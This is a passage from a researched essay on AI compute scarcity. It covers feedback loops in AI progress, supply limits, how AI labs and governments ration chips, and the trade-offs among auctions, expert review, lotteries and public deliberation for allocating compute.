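Growth settles at 2.5 times *p* with a software loop of 0.6 alone, at 1.4 times *p* with an economic loop of 0.3 alone, and at ten times *p* with both. If the economic loop were 0.5 instead, the sum of the two would be 1.1 and growth would keep accelerating, even though it would level off with either loop alone.

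In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. Real growth would hit physical limits first, so the result is best read as a sign of strong acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. People who expect human judgement to remain a bottleneck would doubt that AI will do so.

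The economic loop is also limited by manufacturing: for the industry as a whole, it can't run much faster than chipmakers can expand. A single company that earns more can outbid others for existing chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's total tripled. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's compute and kept growing fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, would need all of it within five years. If the whole industry has more to spend and chip output can't rise, the extra money raises prices instead.

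### Limits on spending and building

Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and wider economic growth as possible limits on compute. Economic growth could become a limit if spending on compute keeps rising at its current pace. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If it tripled its spending every year, it would spend $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is more than a tenth of what the United States now produces in a year, and other companies would be competing for the same money.

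If the industry's spending on chips stopped growing but chips kept improving at the current rate, each year's new chips would still provide 32% more computing power than the previous year's. That is far below the recent growth of 150% a year. If AI progress depends mainly on compute, as forecasts based on OpenAI's spending projections assume, it would then slow sharply.

The limit could rise if AI made the economy grow much faster, as the economic loop predicts. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because AI has to add a lot to economic output before investors reach the most they are willing to spend. Investors may stop well before that if revenue disappoints them.

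So far, supply has grown faster than in even some bold forecasts. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year for three years, but the stock tripled that year. One year of fast growth doesn't refute the economic argument, though, because spending can grow very fast until it becomes too large to sustain.

Local opposition has already led to the cancellation of some data-centre projects. A company that finds another site can use the same chips there, so it loses time rather than compute. Still, if opposition delayed every new data centre by six months while capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have 37% less capacity at any given date than without the delay. Capacity would then grow as fast as before. Opposition would reduce the growth rate only if delays kept lengthening or if companies ran out of places with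 willing residents and enough power.

### Months or years

Higher prices can relieve some shortages within months by encouraging owners to rent out idle chips and keep older ones running, and by encouraging memory makers to shift production from phones to AI. In 2025, AI buyers competed with the makers of phones, cars and consoles for the same supplies, which raised the prices those makers paid. This relief runs out once most of the available production has moved to AI.

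After that, higher prices can increase supply only by funding new factories and power stations, which take years to build. Losing TSMC's production in Taiwan would also cause a shortage lasting years, since no other manufacturer could quickly replace it. A limit on spending could last even longer, because the same budget would buy fewer chips as prices rose.

Memory seems to be moving into the slower category. It still made up a large share of chip costs five months after Micron's warning, which suggests that higher prices hadn't solved the problem, although the share may also be large because newer chips contain more memory. The computing capacity added each quarter kept growing quickly, but chips could still be scarce if demand grew faster.

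Demand for compute inside AI companies can grow much faster than factories can expand. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If these agents used 1% of a company's research compute and kept doubling monthly, they would need all of it in less than seven months. In that time, a supply growing 2.5-fold a year would increase by about 70%, so the company would have to ration its chips long before new factories could help.

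## How compute is divided today

AI companies already ration compute, though no single authority divides the world's supply. Managers allocate chips within each company, while suppliers and buyers do so by contract. Governments restrict where chips can go and pay for a small share of them.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described years of compute scarcity in taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about dividing it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter and that one safety team got far less compute than the company had promised.

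Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide its compute between developing models, internal use and serving customers, according to the notes to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview with the company's finance chief. The company uses three kinds of chip interchangeably, which presumably makes it easier to move capacity between these uses.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, takes part in allocating its compute. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour a week looking at how much each project and team is using. Even Waymo, the self-driving car business, needs some of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Asked how he compares such different projects, Pichai said he tries to judge their long-term value "in some intuitive way", by imagining how large the market might be in five to ten years. He hopes AI will soon help him with this.

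In these accounts, senior managers use their judgement to allocate chips, and teams don't bid for them in an internal market. But the managers do follow some priorities. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026) reports that when Google announced its results for the second quarter of 2026, Pichai said its first priority for TPUs was having enough to compete in developing the most advanced models. After that, Google uses its chips mainly to run its own models for consumers and businesses. For customers who want the bare chips, it increasingly looks for ways to put TPUs in the customers' own data centres or those of other companies.

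Anthropic seems to protect research in a similar way. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Rao as saying that the company won't let compute for model development fall below a certain level, "even if it means it's harder to serve customers". The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026 in its S-1, the filing a company makes with the US market regulator before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used those accounts to estimate how the company divides its compute spending. The table adds Epoch AI's estimates from press reports.

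| Company | Period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic | first half of 2025 | at least 52% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic | all of 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

(In the two half-year rows, free use of Claude accounts for most of the remainder.)

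OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Brockman has complained that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year while its spending on serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, partly because it ran out of capacity. The company told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute.

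Keeping chips for research is expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used $2.4 billion of compute to serve customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, or nearly $7 per dollar of compute. If the customers it couldn't serve would have paid at the same rate, each dollar of compute it kept for research cost it nearly $7 in revenue. The real cost is probably lower, because those customers may have been the least willing to pay. Still, the company must expect a lot from its research to give up even a fraction of that revenue.

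If OpenAI had moved all its chips from customers to research, its research compute would have risen by only about a third in 2024 but would have doubled in 2025. The same move would have increased Anthropic's research compute by at most 40% in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI probably has more room to expand research suddenly.

Researchers also compete with one another. A person familiar with OpenAI's research plans told The Irish Times (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026) that the company was getting big gains by scaling up compute, algorithms and data, but that original "blue-sky" research had become "quite tough". The source said things were "increasingly political" for people outside the central teams. This is one anonymous account from a time when senior staff were leaving, but it describes what one would expect when managers have to choose between a proven method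 and an untested idea.

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's total, counting the chips that run DeepMind's models for customers. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Meta has since made frontier AI a higher priority.

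### Between companies

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its median figures are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together, the five were using a little under two fifths of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide. The rest probably includes compute used by smaller developers and companies running freely available models, and compute used for recommendation systems and for AI for images, biology and robotics.

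OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their share depends on what they can rent. Tom's Hardware compiled Anthropic's main agreements from the S-1:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | about $161 billion | five years from delivery | only if Broadcom defaults |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
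| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | partly, if Lambda can't secure the building in time |

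A supply agreement with AMD and a further order of Google's chips bring Anthropic's total to roughly $800 billion. That sum mixes minimum payments with upper limits, so Anthropic may pay less. Reuters, working from a confidential draft, earlier put the company's expected spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

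Suppliers and buyers both have reasons to sign such long contracts. A supplier has to spend billions on chips, buildings and power before it can charge anyone, and a signed contract makes it easier to borrow the money. Some contracts are signed before the data centre is in place. For example, either Lambda or Anthropic can cancel most of their deal if Lambda fails to lease the site. The buyer needs thousands of chips for months at a time and can't risk losing them to a higher bidder halfway through a training run. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

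Long-term contracts concentrate any shortage on buyers who don't have them. Suppose a cloud company has 100 chips and has promised 80 of them to long-term customers. If buyers want 110 chips in total at the current price, those without contracts want 30, but only 20 are left. The overall shortage is about 9%, but a third of the orders outside the contracts go unfilled unless the price rises until some buyers give up. The long-term customers keep paying the price they agreed to.

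Short-term rental prices for computing power rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic tells investors that the short-term capacity it buys when demand exceeds its plans typically costs more. Its deal with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceXAI had chips to spare and rented them to a competitor that wanted them more, much as a simple market model would predict.

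But most of the large suppliers also invest in, resell or compete with the companies that rent from them. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. They and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies' cloud businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, it earns the rent, a cut of some of the sales those chips make possible, and a gain on its shares if Anthropic does well. It would earn only the rent from a start-up that offered the same amount. So a supplier that has invested in a customer has reason to prefer that customer even if it pays somewhat less.

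A supplier can also keep chips for itself, as Google does when it puts its own models first. Pichai says the cloud team would also like more compute than it has. But he calls Google's signed contracts "sacrosanct", so a customer who wants to be sure of getting chips has a strong reason to sign early.

Ordinary users have even less say over how much compute they get. Many people pay a fixed monthly price for Claude, so extra use costs them nothing. If too many of them want the model at once, Anthropic can't raise the price of each request, so it has to limit use or let the service slow down. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that new usage limits frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. Podcast Digest interprets the limits as a choice to protect research, which is plausible given what Rao said, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures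 that would confirm it.

Anthropic could have raised prices instead of rationing usage, but in September 2026 it released models that cost customers less per task, through both lower prices and greater efficiency. A company that expects to have far more chips next year may prefer to keep its customers now, even if it has to limit their usage, especially when OpenAI's rival coding tool is growing quickly.

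### What governments control

Governments' main influence is over where chips can go. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The first rules set performance limits, and Nvidia made slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers to meet them. The US government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply.

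US policy then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. In May it dropped a Biden administration rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. That summer it agreed to let H20 sales resume in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the stronger H200, with the US government taking 25%.

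These controls divide compute by country, largely regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. While chips are scarce, they don't reduce the world's supply much, because factories can make chips for other buyers instead of China. Their main effect is to move compute towards American companies and the data centres of US allies. However, Chinese companies could generally still rent chips in data centres abroad in 2025, since the rules covered the export of hardware.

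Governments also pay for computing that researchers and smaller companies couldn't otherwise afford. The best-known programmes stood as follows at the end of 2025:

| Programme | Size | Who can use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | no large stock of its own; lends time on government machines and on capacity that companies donate | US researchers and teachers | pilot since January 2024; plans for a permanent operating centre |
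| Genesis Mission (US) | the Energy Department's supercomputers, with a 100,000-chip machine planned | national laboratories and their partners | began by presidential order in November 2025 |
| European AI Factories | 19 chosen sites; the largest machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 chips | European researchers, start-ups and smaller companies | some sites running, others in preparation |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | UK researchers and smaller companies | running; a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
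| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 chips, which private companies own | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | running, at a subsidised price of under $1 an hour |

In most of these programmes, applicants describe a project, and officials or expert panels choose among the proposals. India's programme works more like a discount, because the government pays part of the rent for chips that private companies supply.

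JUPITER, Isambard-AI and the Indian pool had about 67,000 chips between them. Even if every one matched an H100, they would have had less than a seventh of the computing power at the site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, which held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. The comparison leaves out Europe's older machines and the supercomputers at US national laboratories, which also do a lot of work unrelated to AI. The machine planned for the Genesis Mission would narrow the gap, since 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips have more computing power than 200,000 H100s. But many research teams share each public machine, while a company can use most of a private cluster for one model.

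### Who goes short

These arrangements favor buyers that can commit billions of dollars years ahead and research teams whose work will clearly improve the next model. A university group can't sign a contract that runs to 2033, so it has to apply for public computing or pay the short-term price, which, unlike a contracted price, rises in a shortage. Judging from how the contracts work, the groups most likely to go short are those working on problems that have no paying customers or take a long time to produce results, including unconventional AI research. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the compute outside the leading laboratories, so outsiders can't say how much of it goes to medicine, climate science or anything else.

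Long contracts also tie the companies to commercial work. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic will need enough customers to cover that. If a contract requires payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, leaving them idle saves little more than their running costs.

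Public documents omit some of the facts that outsiders most need. The S-1 leaves the total of Anthropic's commitments blank and doesn't show how the company divides compute between training, research and customers. Google DeepMind publishes less, and Epoch AI's estimate for it ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The $5.9 billion or more that Anthropic spent on research, training and internal use in six months could have gone mainly to large training runs, small experiments or AI agents. Forecasts of how much research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips depend on that breakdown.

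## Ways to divide scarce compute among problems

AI companies and chip suppliers allocate most of the world's compute, and neither group has to compare all the problems that compute could help solve. In his September 2025 blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared two such problems. With 10 gigawatts of compute, he wrote, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. If compute is limited, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize". He thought nobody would want to make that choice, and proposed building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

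Panchutantra (2025), in *Sam Altman says AI could one day cure cancer*, reports that Altman gave no calculation behind the 10 gigawatts and that cancer specialists were cautious about the idea. Altman also expected the factory to take years to reach its target. Until then, people will have to divide the existing compute, and even afterwards somebody would have to decide how to use each new gigawatt.

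His two goals also use compute differently. Tutoring needs inference compute for as long as there are students. Cancer research might use a great deal for a few years, but new drugs still have to go through slow trials on patients. Extra chips help cancer patients only until trials, laboratories or data limit progress.

### Equal marginal value

Suppose a government has 14 units of compute to divide among cancer research, tutoring and weather forecasting. With *c* units, cancer research produces 3√*c* points of value, tutoring 2√*c* and forecasting √*c*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less value than the one before.

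| Units for cancer, tutoring and forecasting | Total value |
|---|---|
| 14, 0 and 0 | 11.2 |
| 4.67 each | 13.0 |
| 7, 4.67 and 2.33 | 13.8 |
| 9, 4 and 1 | 14.0 |

Giving all the compute to the most valuable problem is the worst of these choices. Dividing it in proportion to the 3, 2 and 1 comes close to the best split but still gives cancer too little.

To find the best split, the government can start anywhere and keep moving compute to wherever one more unit would add the most. From an equal split, moving one unit from forecasting to cancer research gains about 0.66 points and loses about 0.25. Such moves stop paying once an extra unit would add the same amount everywhere. Economists call that amount the marginal value. For a problem that yields *a*√*c*, it is

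$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{c}}$$

With 9, 4 and 1 units, this comes to 3/6, 2/4 and 1/2, so the marginal value is 0.5 for all three problems.

The rule can fail when a project needs a minimum amount of compute. If two projects each produce 10 points with 10 units and nothing with fewer, splitting 14 units equally between them produces nothing. The government should then choose one project, at random if necessary.

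A harder difficulty is that nobody knows the curves. If the government mistakenly thinks forecasting is worth 3√*c* and cancer research √*c*, it will give them 9 units and 1 unit, and the total value will fall to 10. Splitting the units equally between them, which requires no knowledge of the curves, would have produced 13. If the government considers only this ranking and its reverse, it should act on its best guess instead of splitting equally only when it is at least 74% sure of being right.

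More research could improve those guesses, but it can't settle how many hours of tutoring are worth one year of a patient's life. People who agree on every forecast may still disagree about that trade-off.

### This year's problems or next year's compute

Compute can also go towards making more compute available later. Suppose the government has 100 units this year and expects 100 next year. It moves a share *s* of this year's units to improving AI itself, and the improvements raise next year's supply of effective compute to 100(1 + *gs*), where *g* is the return on the units it moved. Over the two years, cancer research, tutoring and forecasting together get

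$$100(1-s)+100(1+gs)=200+100s(g-1)$$

The total rises only if *g* is greater than 1. If the government moves 20 units and *g* is 2, the three problems get 80 units this year and 140 next year, or 220 in all. If *g* is 0.5, they get 80 and then 110, or 190 in all, which is less than the 200 they would get with no investment.

The dispute over bottlenecks is therefore a dispute over *g*. If the software view is right, a small investment could return many times its size. If any of the proposed bottlenecks limits progress early, most of the investment is wasted.

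In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reports that the GPT‑5.6 Sol model helped to optimise the software that serves customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. The same budget can now serve 25% more demand. If 100 units had all been serving customers and the optimisation work had taken up five of them for a year, *g* would be 5. If it had taken up 50, *g* would be 0.5. Friar doesn't say how much compute the work used, so *g* can't be calculated from her figures.

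Even a good average return doesn't justify unlimited investment. Suppose the first ten units of compute that go to self-improvement add 30 units next year, the next ten add 15 and the ten after that add five. The average return on all 30 units is about 1.7, but the government should stop at 20 because the last ten use more compute than they add.

The threshold of 1 also depends on the two-year horizon. If the gain lasted for five years after the investment, *g* would only have to exceed 0.2. But some of this year's patients won't be alive to benefit next year. If a unit next year is worth only 0.8 of a unit now, the two-year threshold rises to 1.25. These calculations also leave out the dangers of faster AI progress, which could outweigh even a high return.

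### Prices and auctions

An auction can find the best split even if the auctioneer knows nothing about cancer or tutoring and each buyer knows only its own work. The auctioneer raises the price until the buyers want only 14 units in total. At a price of 0.5 points per unit, the cancer researchers buy nine, because a tenth unit would be worth slightly less than its price. The tutors buy four and the forecasters buy one.

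Sellers can also use prices to sort buyers by urgency. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT‑5.6 Sol that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, so customers who can wait have a reason to leave it to others. According to dev.ua, Altman expects companies to sell AI by usage, with price and availability depending on how much compute exists.

The auction works this well only if buyers can pay what compute is worth to them. Suppose the cancer patients are poor and can pay only a third of what research is worth to them. The researchers then bid as though their work produced only √*c* points, and the auction gives them 2.3 units, tutoring 9.3 and forecasting 2.3. The total value is 12.2 points, less than an equal split would have produced. A government could give the researchers money to bid with, but it would then have to decide how much cancer research is worth, which the auction was supposed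 to make unnecessary.

The rental market for chips is the real precedent for dividing compute, and it moves compute quickly, even between competitors such as SpaceXAI and Anthropic. But rents reflect what buyers will pay, so they are poor evidence that chips go to the problems where they would do the most good. Suppliers' stakes in their customers and multi-year contracts also weaken the link between rent and need.

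### Expert review

Research that benefits people who will never pay for it usually gets computer time from a committee. The best-known example in the United States is INCITE, a programme that allocates up to 60% of the time on two of the Energy Department's largest supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora. International panels of scientists judge each proposal's merit and likely impact, while staff at the computing centres check that the project can use the machine well. A committee of managers from the programme and the centres then makes the awards, giving the most weight to potential impact.

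For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals asking for more than 141 million node-hours (a node-hour is one server working for an hour). It chose 75 projects, according to OLCF (2026), the computing centre that runs Frontier. One team got about 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to study a protein on the surface of HIV, and another got 470,000 to study the gas between galaxies.

Each INCITE review panel covers a single discipline, so its members can compare two fusion projects with some confidence. The panels have no common scale for comparing an HIV project with one on intergalactic gas, so the awards committee has to use its judgement. Reviewers may also prefer people with a record of success. INCITE partly offsets this by reserving 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 such projects won awards for 2026.

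Reviewing proposals takes time and labour. Proposals for computing time in 2027 were due by mid-June 2026, with awards expected in November. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers of public research computers in Britain described reviews that took 60 to 100 hours of staff time. It concludes that human review, rather than hardware, now limits how far these programmes can grow. AI could make this worse if it lets people write many more proposals without making reviewers much faster.

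Applicants also have reason to ask for more than they need. Most British centres charge a project for the computing it reserves, even if the project does nothing useful with it. DiRAC, which serves British physicists and astronomers, tries to limit excessive requests with credits that expire every quarter, and it investigates projects that use too little of their share. In the United States, supercomputer staff have moved unused time to busier projects every quarter, according to *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015). One scientist in that study chose how many simulations to run based on how long they took to manage, so even a generous award of compute wouldn't have sped up the work much.

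Evaluations of public supercomputers have found large benefits. A study for EPSRC, a British research funder, put the return at £6.50 to £19.50 for every pound spent, and the British weather service estimated nine to one for its own machines, though the two used different methods. Both studies estimate the benefits of having the computers, not whether an auction or a lottery would have allocated their time better. One director told Zachariadis and colleagues that how much science a project produces is "poorly correlated" with the computing units it uses, which suggests that reviewers would struggle to estimate the curves in the 14-unit example.

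### Direction in an emergency

In March 2020, the White House, two US government science agencies and IBM created the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in less than a week. It asked the owners of large computers to give free computing time to people studying the virus. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project began two days later. The consortium grew within months to 43 members with more than 50,000 GPUs, according to its own account, *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022).

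The organisers saved time by using an existing application system and replacing legal contracts with a simple statement of intent. They kept expert review, with scientists checking each proposal's merit and a second committee then matching it to a suitable machine. Because members joined voluntarily, the Consortium is evidence that governments can coordinate volunteers quickly, but not that they could take chips from unwilling companies as fast.

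By the end of 2021, the Consortium had supported more than 115 projects, which had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other results. The Consortium itself described the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as "mixed". The projects closest to patients did worst. Compute was no longer their main constraint, and they may have struggled because the teams had less experience with supercomputers, couldn't get patient data and had few links to hospitals.

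In November 2020 the Consortium began to favour work that might help patients within six months, according to Nextgov's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium Shifts Focus to Patient Outcomes* (2020). A European programme received 80 proposals in four months and gave out more than half a billion core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). Its organisers concluded that even in a crisis they needed rigorous review to keep out projects that couldn't produce results soon, as Medical Xpress' *Viral lessons from supercomputing* (2021) reports.

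Both programmes used machines that other researchers would have wanted. To judge whether the switch was worthwhile, we would need to know what those researchers would have achieved with them. We would also need to know how much computing the programmes used, which the Consortium can't fully report because its projects had no shared accounting system.

Officials can also use emergency powers too freely. The British government reserves the right to pause projects on its AI supercomputers for "urgent national requirements", and a government that alone decides what is urgent could favour its allies or fashionable industries. Even without an emergency, companies backed by its Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That may be good industrial policy, but it depends on officials'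 ability to pick companies.

### An equal slice for everyone

Altman has also suggested giving compute to the public. On the All-In podcast, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Each person would get a share of the compute that runs a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to TechSpot. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* describes a version that divides part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, who can use, sell or pool their shares.

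Giving people their own slices of compute would let them pursue goals that no committee or company would pay for. If they can sell their slices, compute can still move to the buyers who value it most, and the public gets the money. In the auction example, poor cancer patients would start with compute of their own, and together they could bid more.

Dividing the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person just under three minutes of one chip a day. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's share would be worth about $34. If the supply of compute grew a hundredfold and the price stayed the same, the share would be worth $3,400, but the price would probably fall.

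A training run with 60,000 chips for 120 days, roughly the size of GPT-4.5's, would need about ten million people to donate their yearly shares of compute. They would have little reason to donate, because someone who sells her share keeps the money and still benefits from any cancer drug that other people's shares help to discover. If most people reason this way, research gets too little compute even though nearly everyone wants the result. Economists call this free riding, and it is the usual argument for funding such research through taxes.

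No government has tried universal basic compute on a large scale. The closest experiment involving Altman gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month in cash. A US programme called ACCESS gives researchers credits they can convert from one machine to another at exchange rates based on performance tests. ACCESS shows a common unit of compute is practical, but researchers have to apply for the credits rather than receiving them as a right.

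In his blog post *Three Observations*, Altman was open to giving everyone a "compute budget" but thought that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same thing.

### Lotteries among good projects

The UK already uses chance to allocate AI compute. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, described the method for one call in *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. The call offered about two million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. Each applicant had to review about five other proposals or face rejection. UKRI put applicants and the proposals they scored in separate pools, so nobody could improve their own chances by marking down a rival.

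Proposals fall into three tiers based on their scores. The top tier gets compute first, and UKRI draws lots within it if there isn't enough for every proposal. If any compute is left, UKRI draws lots in the middle tier until it runs out.

A simpler scheme gives out up to 10,000 GPU-hours at a time. A staff member does a light review of each application, and draws take place every two weeks, with priority for first-time users in the top tier. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

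Drawing lots makes most sense when reviewers can't tell good proposals apart and each project needs a full award. It saves reviewers from arguing over tiny differences in score, and it gives unknown researchers the same chance as famous ones. But it is a bad way to divide compute that several projects could share. In the 14-unit example, giving everything to one problem at random would produce 7.5 points on average, little more than half what an equal split would produce.

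Researchers can also try to improve their odds in a lottery by entering more than once. The simpler scheme sets no limit on how many applications a researcher can submit, as long as each stands alone, so one person could use AI to write dozens. A limit on entries would address this, but researchers could then ask their colleagues to apply for them.

The strongest argument for a lottery may be that it would let a government measure how much difference compute makes. Only chance separates the winners in a tier from the losers, so UKRI could follow both groups for a few years and compare their results. This would be a public version of the trial Ho and Whitfill proposed. Ordinary expert review can't provide this evidence as easily, because reviewers give compute to the projects they already think are better.

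### Letting the public decide

Expertise doesn't settle disagreements about values, and a vote can leave the losing side with very little. Suppose 51% of people value the three problems as in the original example, while 49% swap the values of cancer research and forecasting. If the majority chooses its favourite split, it gets 14 points by its own standards and the minority gets 10 by its own. If they compromise on an equal split, each side gets 13.

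In public deliberation, ordinary people look for such compromises by hearing evidence and arguing before they decide. In 1989 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began letting residents set priorities for part of its investment budget, and many cities have since copied the idea. Residents there chose among things they knew, such as paved streets and drains, but few people could judge whether a proposal for simulating proteins needs a million node-hours. A public assembly is therefore better suited to deciding how much compute should go to medicine, education or climate than to choosing individual projects.

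Altman has called for something like this on a larger scale. In another blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he argues that AI users should have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on". He says the conversation about those bounds should start soon but doesn't propose a way to hold it.

The conversation would also have to cover what fairness means. Zachariadis and colleagues found that people who fund and run British research computers defined it in different ways: rewarding scientific merit, giving each group a share in proportion to what it pays, treating everyone equally, or serving national priorities. Their survey had only ten respondents, but they found the same disagreement in interviews with seven organisations.

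Deliberation is slow, and whoever chooses the experts and writes the questions can steer the result. It also works badly for secret work, because participants can't discuss projects they aren't allowed to know about.

### How the methods compare

These entries are judgements based on the precedents and examples, except where they give a time.

| Method | Value produced | Fairness | Speed | Resistance to capture | Secret or dangerous work |
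|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market or auction | high if buyers can pay what compute is worth to them | favours the rich | immediate if chips are available | weak against dominant buyers and suppliers | protects secrets but doesn't check purposes |
| Expert review | good within a field, uncertain between fields | rewards merit, can disadvantage newcomers | about five months at INCITE | moderate, since experts may favour familiar work | can reject dangerous projects |
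| Emergency direction | high if a lack of compute is holding back the response | puts other users last | two days in 2020 | weak if officials alone declare the emergency | needs agreements in advance |
| Equal entitlements | good for personal uses, poor for shared goals | equal shares | fast once the system exists | strong at first, weaker if a few buyers collect the slices | poor, because pooled slices are hard to trace |
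| Lottery after screening | good if the projects look equally promising | equal chances within a tier | about a month in UKRI's simpler scheme | strong, if entries are limited | as good as the screening |
| Public deliberation | good for choosing goals, poor for choosing projects | gives everyone a say | months | depends on who sets the agenda | poor for secret work |

A drug company may refuse to share its data with reviewers, while a project that could help someone make a pathogen needs more scrutiny than usual. The Consortium accepted only work that researchers could publish, which by its own account probably made it less useful to companies developing treatments. INCITE accepts confidential commercial projects if the applicants pay the full cost, but their proposals go through the same peer review and must not contain the confidential information. This protects trade secrets but hides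 some details from the people who judge the risks. For dangerous projects, a small panel with security clearance would probably work better than any of the open methods.

Nobody has tried these methods on the same problems, so there is little direct evidence on how they compare. Zachariadis and colleagues compared only the rules that decide whose job a shared computer runs next. In a simulation of a crowded machine, users waited an average of 113 minutes when served in order of arrival. A rule based on the size of each job cut this to 81 minutes and treated users much more equally, although the machine did slightly less work. In further tests, no rule was best for all three of waiting time, fairness and use of the machine. When they replayed real records from a US university computer that was only a quarter full, every rule gave nearly the same result, so the choice of method matters most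 when compute is scarce.

A country can also combine these methods. A public assembly could divide the national supply among broad goals, experts could remove weak or dangerous proposals, and a lottery could choose among those that remain. The government could auction part of the supply to pay for the rest, and set the terms for emergencies in advance. UKRI already combines review, a lottery and the right to interrupt projects.

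Public programmes are so small, however, that a better allocation method would change little on its own. The two million GPU-hours in UKRI's larger lottery would run 60,000 chips for about 33 hours. To use these methods on a meaningful share of the world's compute, governments would have to buy far more of it or require companies to give some up.

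## Limiting or reserving the compute used for self-improvement

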